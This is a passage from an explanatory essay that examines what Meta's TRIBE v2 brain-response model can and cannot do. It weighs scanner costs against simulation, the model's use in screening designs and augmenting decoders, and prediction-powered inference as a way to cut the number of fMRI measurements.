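The best recent example for Mineault's side is *A hippocampal digital Twin reveals latent structure in freely flying bats* (Lowet, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a network on both the flights of bats and the activity of their hippocampus, a region important for navigation. Inside the network, different routes between the same two places had similar representations, although the routes were far apart in space. This led the researchers to look for the same pattern in the recorded neurons, and they found that the neurons fired at corresponding stages of the different routes. The study also partly answers Brunton's objection, since the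 bats chose their own flights and the model included their movements.

Others doubt that researchers can learn much from a network they don't understand. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations with AlphaFold. The equations predict the shape of a nerve impulse with four variables, and also explain it by the flow of sodium and potassium. AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well but gives people no comparable explanation. D'Ascoli and colleagues themselves compare their field's direction to that of structural biology after AlphaFold.

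Researchers can come to understand a black-box model better, and a network is much easier to examine than a brain. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) argues that although AI models were not built to explain the brain, researchers can alter them and study the effects, much as biologists do with flies or mice. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) similarly tested individual units of the mouse model by Wang and colleagues, using standard stimuli as a physiologist would to test neurons.

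### Five patterns in the output layer

d'Ascoli and colleagues looked inside TRIBE v2 too, though only at its last layer. For an unseen subject, this layer contains 1,152 maps of the cortex, one for each number that the transformer produces. They used independent component analysis, a method that finds a few patterns, as statistically independent of one another as possible, that can be mixed to approximate the original maps. They then compared the patterns with maps from NeuroSynth, a tool that combines the results of published brain studies by keyword. Each of the five patterns closely matched one keyword: "primary auditory", "language", "motion", "default network" or "visual". The default network is a set of regions that is especially active when people let their minds wander.

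This supports the idea that the model's predictions follow real divisions of the cortex. But d'Ascoli and colleagues extracted only five patterns and compared them with only five keywords, without explaining either choice. They call these the "top five" components, although the method doesn't rank components and they extracted no others. The software also first reduces the 1,152 maps to the five dimensions along which they vary most, so the analysis leaves out any finer structure. Comparing the patterns with every keyword in the database, and repeating the analysis with ten or twenty patterns, would be more convincing.

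It is also unclear how much the model contributed. Jessica Damoiseaux and colleagues found similar networks in 2006 by applying independent component analysis directly to scans of people at rest. Activity in regions of the same network rises and falls together, so any model that fits the recordings well should pick up the pattern. Running the analysis on the linear baseline would show whether the transformer adds anything. Either way, the five maps can only show which regions are active together, not what those regions compute.

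### What each kind of input adds

d'Ascoli and colleagues also retrained the model with only some of its inputs on the recordings of four people watching *Friends* and films. Of the three inputs on their own, video gave the highest average accuracy and text the lowest. Using all three improved predictions most where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, by up to 50 percent over the best single input. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the model captures interactions between the senses.

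The improvement doesn't establish this, because a parcel with some neurons that respond to pictures and others that respond to sounds could produce the reported gain without combining anything. Suppose the parcel's signal is the sum of two equally large, uncorrelated responses, one to pictures and one to sound. A perfect video model would correlate with the signal at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, and so would a perfect audio model. A model with both inputs would reach 1, an improvement of 41 percent, even though neither response affects the other. With three such responses and inputs, the improvement would be 73 percent. Noise lowers all these correlations by the same factor, so the percentages stay the same.

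An interaction means that the response to pictures and sound together differs from what the separate responses would add up to:

interaction = *g*(both) − *g*(pictures only) − *g*(sound only) + *g*(neither)

where *g* is the model's predicted response. A purely linear model always gives zero, while TRIBE v2's transformer could give something else. Researchers could calculate this for any film clip, then scan people watching the clip with and without its soundtrack to see whether real brains show the same interaction.

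Good predictions of the signal in a part of the brain don't establish what that part does. In their modality maps, d'Ascoli and colleagues included the lateral ventricles among the structures below the cortex, and found that text and sound both helped to predict the signal in parts of them. The ventricles are fluid-filled cavities with no neurons that could process language. The model may well predict the signal there correctly, but the signal may come from neighbouring tissue, or from fluid that moves as blood vessels widen and narrow.

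## Whether simulation can replace scanner time

Meta says at the top of its TRIBE v2 announcement that researchers can test theories "without requiring human subjects". A few paragraphs later, it says they can do so without needing human subjects "in every experiment", which leaves room for scanning people in some of them. d'Ascoli and colleagues are more cautious. They suggest using the model to pilot naturalistic studies, pre-screen protocols and add statistical power to existing datasets. These uses all depend on scanning people, either beforehand or afterwards.

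Together, these statements describe four ways to save scanner time. Researchers could run a simulation instead of a study, or use it to decide which study to run. They could also add synthetic fMRI to a small set of real recordings, or simulate responses to many stimuli and correct the result with a few real measurements. These approaches differ considerably in the evidence for them and in how much scanning they could save.

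### What scanning and simulating cost

An American university laboratory pays roughly $600 to $750 for a daytime hour in its own university's scanner. The lower figure comes from Stanford's Lucas Center's *Scan Rates FY26* (2026) and the higher one from the University of Pennsylvania's *Services and Rates*. The rates in Washington University in St. Louis' *MRI Facility* and the Martinos Center's *Core Services Fee Schedule* fall in between. Researchers from elsewhere pay considerably more:

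| Centre | Internal or government-funded study, per hour | Outside academic or non-profit user, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Lucas Center | $600 | $924 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $690 | $862 |
| Martinos Center | $695 | $1,001 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $750 | $1,219 |

The Stanford, Martinos and Pennsylvania rates are for budget years that began in the second half of 2025. Pennsylvania advises researchers to allow for a rise of 3 percent a year, and Washington University in St. Louis expects about 5 percent, so current prices are probably a little higher. Stanford lowers its rate to $400 in the evenings and at weekends, and Washington University takes 70 percent off between midnight and seven in the morning.

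The budget below estimates the total cost of a localizer study with 20 participants, assuming scanner time at $700 an hour. The FaceBody task takes about half an hour, and an anatomical scan and getting the person in and out of the machine take most of another half hour. The charge for a neuroradiologist to check each person's scan comes from the New York State Psychiatric Institute (NYSPI). The payment to participants and the number of extra sessions are guesses.

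| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sessions | 3 × $700 | $2,100 |
| Main sessions | 20 × $700 | $14,000 |
| Sessions lost to head movement or no-shows | 2 × $700 | $1,400 |
| Neuroradiology readings | 20 × $65 | $1,300 |
| Payment to participants | 20 × $50 | $1,000 |
| **Total** | | **$19,800** |

Salaries would come on top, but a simulation needs somebody to prepare the stimuli and analyse the results too.

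Nasirzadeh Orang and While needed about an hour on one V100, an older data-centre GPU, to predict the responses to 120 charts, each shown as a three-second video. At that speed, FaceBody's 1,440 pictures would take 12 hours as separate videos. Shown in one sequence with d'Ascoli and colleagues' timing, the pictures would last 3.2 hours and take about 32 hours to process, if computing time is proportional to video length. If the GPU rents for $3 an hour, the simulation would cost between $36 and $96, at least 200 times less than the scanner study.

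This comparison leaves out the cost of building the model. d'Ascoli and colleagues extracted the embeddings in 24 hours on 128 GPUs, then trained the model in another 24 hours on one GPU. The total of 3,096 GPU hours would cost about $9,300 at the same rental rate, not counting failed attempts or the original training of the three frozen networks. The 451.6 hours of training scans would cost about $316,000 at $700 an hour, 34 times as much as the computing. Other laboratories and their funders had already paid for those scans.

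The training scans took about as much scanner time as 23 studies with 20 one-hour sessions each, so TRIBE v2 would save as much time as those scans used if it made 23 such studies unnecessary. That is a modest amount when spread over many users, and the harder problem is finding 23 studies that a prediction can replace.

### Studies that still need people

To replace a study with a simulation, researchers would have to accept the model's prediction as the result. This is most defensible for comparisons similar to those on which someone has already checked the model, such as one broad category of picture against another. But neuroscientists are also most likely to know the answers to those comparisons already. TRIBE v2 can't simulate many other studies at all, because it has no way to represent what the researchers want to vary.

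Studies of individuals most clearly still need a scanner. A surgeon can't use a prediction for an average brain to locate a particular patient's language regions. Adapting the model to the patient would require scanning them first, and d'Ascoli and colleagues used up to an hour of scans per person. If the goal is only to find the usual regions, Marvi and colleagues' 14-minute localizer is quicker and costs about $160 in scanner time.

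TRIBE v2 also doesn't simulate patients or children, because it was trained on data from healthy volunteers and has no input for age or diagnosis. D'Ascoli and colleagues list development and disease as things the model still has to incorporate. A researcher comparing people with dyslexia to typical readers would have to give it the same text twice, and would get the same map both times. Meta nevertheless addresses its announcement partly to clinical researchers and hopes that simulation will speed up the treatment of neurological disorders. An average healthy response might be a useful reference, but researchers would still have to scan a patient to see how that patient's response differs from it.

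The model also can't simulate a person's behaviour, such as making a choice, recalling a list or, as in the chart experiment, answering a question. It can't simulate touch, smell or balance either.

Some studies also need better timing than fMRI can give. A researcher who wants to know whether the brain detects a grammatical error after 200 or 600 milliseconds needs a method such as magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons almost instantly. The Martinos Center charges $695 an hour for MEG, the same as for its large MRI scanners.

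Later models may fill some of these gaps, but only after someone records the missing data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train a model on it. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) divides the work into ten campaigns, each covering a different area of mental life. In the first, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. They do this in a high-field MRI scanner and, separately, in a MEG system, so the recordings should help fill gaps in both tasks and timing.

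Stanford's plan calls for 31 times as many scanner hours as went into TRIBE v2's training data. That is equivalent to 700 studies of 20 hours each and would cost nearly $10 million at $700 an hour, though Stanford has not disclosed the budget. So models of this kind will probably add to the demand for scanner time over the next few years. They might reduce it later if enough laboratories use the finished model.

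### Screening designs before scanning

Using the model to screen experiments requires much less accuracy than using it to replace scans. A laboratory simulates all the experiments it is considering, then scans people only for the most promising. If the model is wrong about one of those, the scan will reveal the mistake.

Suppose a laboratory has ten candidate designs, three of which would produce a clear effect in people. Running three pilot sessions for each would cost $21,000. Suppose also that the model predicts an effect for 80 percent of the designs that work and 30 percent of those that don't. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for TRIBE v2. On average, the model would pass 2.4 good designs and 2.1 bad ones. Piloting those 4.5 designs would cost about $9,500, and more than half of them would work, compared with three in ten without the model. However, the laboratory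 would lose one in five of its good designs and never find out, because it wouldn't pilot the ones the model rejected.

That loss would be systematic. TRIBE v2 fails on visual position and pitch, so screening with it would tend to rule out even good experiments about them. A laboratory that screened everything this way would slowly drift towards questions the model can already handle. It would be sensible to run a few of the rejected designs anyway, both to protect against this drift and to learn how often the rejections are wrong.

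Screening can also improve the stimuli within one design. A researcher could simulate the response to each of 500 photographs of places and look at those with an unusually strong predicted response in the face area. If one has a poster of a film star in the background, the researcher can replace it. This doesn't require much trust in the model, because a person looks at the picture before deciding. Nasirzadeh Orang and While similarly suggest the model as a cheap way to compare chart designs, but only for their perceptual effects and as a supplement to other methods.

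The word "piloting" promises rather more than this. When researchers pilot a study on people, they find out whether participants understand the instructions, stay awake and have time to press the button. They also begin to learn how much the effect varies from person to person, which they need to know to decide how many people to scan. For a comparison within the same people, a standard rule for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect is

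participants needed ≈ (2.8 × spread between people / average difference)²

If the average difference is 0.2, a study needs about 18 people when the spread is 0.3 and about 71 when it is 0.6. TRIBE v2 could at best supply the average difference, not the spread, so a sample size based on the simulation alone could be wrong by a factor of four.

### Adding synthetic scans to real ones

Meta has tested in detail one way of mixing real and synthetic data. A good decoder for identifying pictures from brain responses needs thousands of training examples from the same person, and few laboratories can afford to record them. In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, published in June 2026, Yohann Benchetrit and colleagues asked how many of those examples TRIBE v2 could supply.

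The researchers used recordings of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, with 9,000 training photographs each, and four from BOLD5000, a public dataset from an ordinary research scanner, with about 4,800 each. For each person, they kept between 10 and 100 percent of the real examples. They picked photographs that the person hadn't seen, turned each into a three-second still video and had TRIBE v2 predict the response of an average brain. They added up to 16 of these synthetic examples for every real one they kept.

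The decoder learned to turn a brain response into an embedding of the picture. The embedding came from DINOv2, an image network that TRIBE v2 doesn't use, to reduce the risk that the two would match merely because they shared features. To score the decoder, Benchetrit and colleagues gave it a real response that it hadn't trained on, ranked the test pictures by how close they were to the embedding it predicted, and checked whether the correct picture was in the top ten. Guessing would succeed 1 percent of the time with the Natural Scenes Dataset's 1,000 test pictures and about 9 percent of the time with BOLD5000's 112.

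They tried two kinds of decoder, a ridge regression and a deeper neural network:

| Dataset and decoder | Real data available | Needed for about 90% of full-data accuracy | Needed for full-data accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes, ridge regression | 10 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| BOLD5000, ridge regression | 13.3 hours | 1.3 hours | 4 hours |
| Natural Scenes, deep network | 10 hours | 7 hours | 9 hours |
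| BOLD5000, deep network | 13.3 hours | 9.3 hours | 12 hours |

The last two columns give the hours of real data a decoder needed when synthetic data was added. With the simple decoder, the savings are large. At best, adding synthetic data raised accuracy by 68 percent over the same amount of real data alone. But even with synthetic data, the deep decoder needed about 90 percent of the real data to match the accuracy it reached with all of the real data. Benchetrit and colleagues suggest that the deep decoder already got more out of the real data, which left less for the synthetic data to improve. A laboratory that wants the best possible decoder should therefore probably expect to save closer to one hour in ten than seven in ten.

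With a tenth of the Natural Scenes data, synthetic examples improved the simple decoder by up to 53 percent, but its accuracy was still only 43 percent of what it achieved with all the real data. BOLD5000's saving in hours is larger partly because it shows one picture every ten seconds, compared with every four in the Natural Scenes Dataset. At full accuracy, the saving was about nine hours for BOLD5000 and three for Natural Scenes, but the number of pictures saved was much closer, at about 3,400 and 2,700.

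The ten-hour figure is a simplification. Participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw each of the 9,000 training pictures three times, which took about 30 hours. Benchetrit and colleagues kept only one viewing of each picture because TRIBE v2 makes only one prediction per picture. This makes the comparison between real and synthetic examples fair, but it doesn't show how much synthetic data would help somebody who had all 30 hours and could average the three viewings to reduce noise.

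### Checking that the predictions helped

More training data can improve a decoder even if the data are poor, because they make it less likely to memorize the real examples. To check for this, Benchetrit and colleagues replaced the synthetic responses with random noise and, separately, shuffled them so that each new picture was paired with TRIBE v2's prediction for a different one. Both controls did worse than the correctly matched predictions. The comparison with shuffling is more convincing, because the shuffled responses are still TRIBE v2's output and differ from the matched ones only in which picture they are paired with. Averaged over different amounts of real data, the matched predictions did best for all eight participants with both decoders.

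The margin was often small. For the simple decoder on the Natural Scenes Dataset, it ranged from 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the amount of synthetic data added. On BOLD5000, it ranged from 3.0 to 7.1 points. TRIBE v2's predictions therefore contain some information about the particular picture, but not much.

Too much synthetic data did harm. The simple decoders usually did best with four to eight synthetic examples for every real one, and the deep decoders levelled off or got worse beyond about four. In an analysis of the simple decoder's errors, a moderate amount of synthetic data brought its average answer closer to the right picture when real data were scarce, but its errors grew again at 16 to one. This is consistent with the average brain's response being a useful guide at first, then obscuring how this person's brain differs.

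When trained without any real brain responses, the simple decoder performed at chance on the Natural Scenes Dataset and slightly above chance on BOLD5000. The deep decoder performed above chance on both. It's remarkable that this training works at all, but the simulated responses are far from good enough to replace real ones.

Benchetrit and colleagues also found a benefit when they had plenty of real data. They trained DynaDiff, a model that reconstructs pictures from brain responses, on all the available data from the four Natural Scenes participants. Adding an equal amount of synthetic data improved seven of eight quality measures for every participant. For example, the correlation between the pixels of the reconstructed and original pictures rose from 0.055 to 0.145. Adding twice as much synthetic data as real data gave a smaller improvement.

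### Why this doesn't carry over to testing hypotheses

The decoding experiment does not justify adding 15 synthetic participants to a study of five and publishing the result as a study of 20. A decoder is scored on real responses, so misleading synthetic examples lower the score and the researcher notices. In a hypothesis test, the average response is itself the result, so synthetic data change it directly, with no separate score to reveal the error.

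Adding simulated data to a small study can make the results badly misleading. In a hypothetical study, five people show an average difference of 0.1 between two conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The *t* value is 0.75, which is not evidence of a difference. The model predicts a difference of 0.3, and the researcher adds 15 copies of that prediction to the data. The average rises to 0.25, the standard deviation shrinks because the copies are identical, and *t* rises to 6.8, which looks like overwhelming evidence even though no one else was scanned.

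Chen, Guo and Li (2026) note in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that treating predictions as observations produces too many false positives. Researchers can validly use a model to add statistical power, but they need real measurements to correct its predictions.

### Correcting predictions with a few measurements

The method is called prediction-powered inference. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many cheap predictions and a few expensive measurements. Such scientists can trust the predictions and risk a biased answer, or ignore them and waste whatever they contain. Prediction-powered inference uses the measurements to find out how wrong the predictions are on average, and subtracts the error:

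estimate = (average prediction over many stimuli) + (average of measured − predicted over a few stimuli)

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much more strongly a brain region responds to faces than to places, and has 2,000 pairs of pictures, each with one face and one place. TRIBE v2 predicts an average difference of 0.30 across all the pairs. The researcher then shows 50 randomly chosen pairs to people in a scanner and measures an average difference of 0.22. The model had predicted 0.32 for those 50, which is 0.10 too high, so the researcher subtracts 0.10 from 0.30 and gets an estimate of 0.20. This correction removes a constant error of any size, which is useful because nobody fully knows the model's errors.

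The method improves precision by correcting for the fact that the 50 measured pairs had, by chance, slightly larger predicted differences than the other pairs (0.32 against 0.30). How well the correction works depends on whether pairs with large predicted differences also have large measured differences.

In a refined version, the researcher multiplies every prediction by a weight λ before using it. The uncertainty then comes from what remains of each measurement *Y* after subtracting the weighted prediction λ*F*. If *r* is the correlation between the two, the variance of that remainder is

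σ*Y*² + λ²σ*F*² − 2λ*r*σ*Y*σ*F*

which is smallest when λ = *r*σ*Y*/σ*F*. Substituting this value leaves σ*Y*²(1 − *r*²). With ideal weighting and an unlimited supply of predictions, the method therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*². The number of measurements needed for a given precision falls by the same factor. The weight has a practical advantage here, because TRIBE v2's predictions are in standard deviations and an analyst may prefer to measure in percent, and λ takes care of the conversion.

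| Correlation *r* | Measurements saved | Stimuli to measure instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 192 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 168 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 128 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 72 |

Because the correlation is squared, a moderately good model saves very little. At a correlation of 0.4, the researcher still has to measure 168 of the 200 stimuli. The saving also shrinks when there are few extra predictions. By Chen and colleagues' formula, a researcher with only as many extra predictions as measurements gets half the full saving. Running more simulations takes little compute, so this shouldn't often be a problem.

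### Which correlation counts

None of the correlations that d'Ascoli and colleagues report for TRIBE v2 can go straight into the table. Prediction-powered inference requires the correlation across stimuli, in one region, for the quantity the researcher wants to estimate, which in the example is the difference between the responses to the face and the place in each pair. The reported value near 0.4 instead compares predicted and measured signals over the course of a film, and the correlation over parcels is calculated across brain regions. Chen and colleagues point out that the correlation for a difference between conditions can be much higher or lower than for each condition on its own.

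Results from other encoding models suggest that the saving will often be small. Ratan Murty and colleagues' correlation of 0.82 would save two-thirds of the measurements, but much of that correlation came from distinguishing faces from places. A researcher who wants the average response to faces gains only from knowing which faces produce stronger responses. Within a single category, the correlation was 0.39, which would save 15 percent of the measurements. Tuckute and colleagues' correlation was 0.30 for sentences shown to new participants, which would save 9 percent. Both groups fitted their models to the kind of stimulus they tested, an advantage that TRIBE v2 lacks.

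With few measurements, the method can even make the estimate worse. The researcher has to work out the weight from the same scarce measurements, and an error in the weight adds to the error in the result. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when this costs more than it gains. If the data follow a normal distribution and predictions are unlimited, the correlation must exceed

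1 / √(*n* − 2)

where *n* is the number of measurements. A correlation of 0.4 pays off from nine measurements on, and one of 0.2 only from 28. If the researcher estimates the weight on one half of the data and applies it to the other, which Mani and colleagues recommend to avoid overconfident results, the thresholds are roughly twice as high.

The measured stimuli must also be a random sample of the whole set. A researcher can't measure only the 50 pairs with the largest predicted differences, because the model's errors on those pairs may differ from its errors on the rest. A researcher also can't use measurements from 50 pairs of photographs to correct the predictions for line drawings.

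### Saving stimuli but not participants

Even a high correlation wouldn't let a laboratory scan fewer people. A measured difference varies between people, between stimuli and from one presentation to the next. If *P* people all see the same *n* pairs of pictures, the variance of the average is roughly

*a*/*P* + *b*/*n* + *c*/(*Pn*)

where *a* is the variance of the effect between people, *b* its variance between pairs and *c* the noise in a single measurement. TRIBE v2 predicts how the average response changes from one pair to another, so it can reduce only *b*/*n*. It makes the same prediction for everybody and therefore has nothing to contribute to the other two terms.

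With *a* = 0.04, *b* = 0.04 and *c* = 1 (invented values again), the possibilities compare as follows:

| Design | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| 20 people, 40 pairs, no predictions | 0.0043 |
| 20 people, 40 pairs, perfect predictions | 0.0033 |
| 40 people, 40 pairs, no predictions | 0.0026 |
| 1 person, 40 pairs, perfect predictions | 0.0650 |

Perfect predictions help less than doubling the number of people scanned, and they can't make up for scanning only one person. The saving of 16 or 64 percent applies to the narrower question of how the particular people scanned respond, on average, to a large set of stimuli. This question comes up in language research, for example, where researchers often use a small number of sentences and hope the result holds for others. But most localizer studies are meant to show something about people in general, and that requires scanning multiple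 people.

Measuring fewer stimuli might not even lower the bill. A saving of 16 percent would cut a half-hour task to about 25 minutes and the whole session from 60 minutes to 55. Stanford's Lucas Center bills in half-hour steps, so it would still charge for the full hour. A saving of 64 percent would cut the session to about 41 minutes, at the same charge. The laboratory would do better to keep the hour and use the spare minutes for a second experiment.
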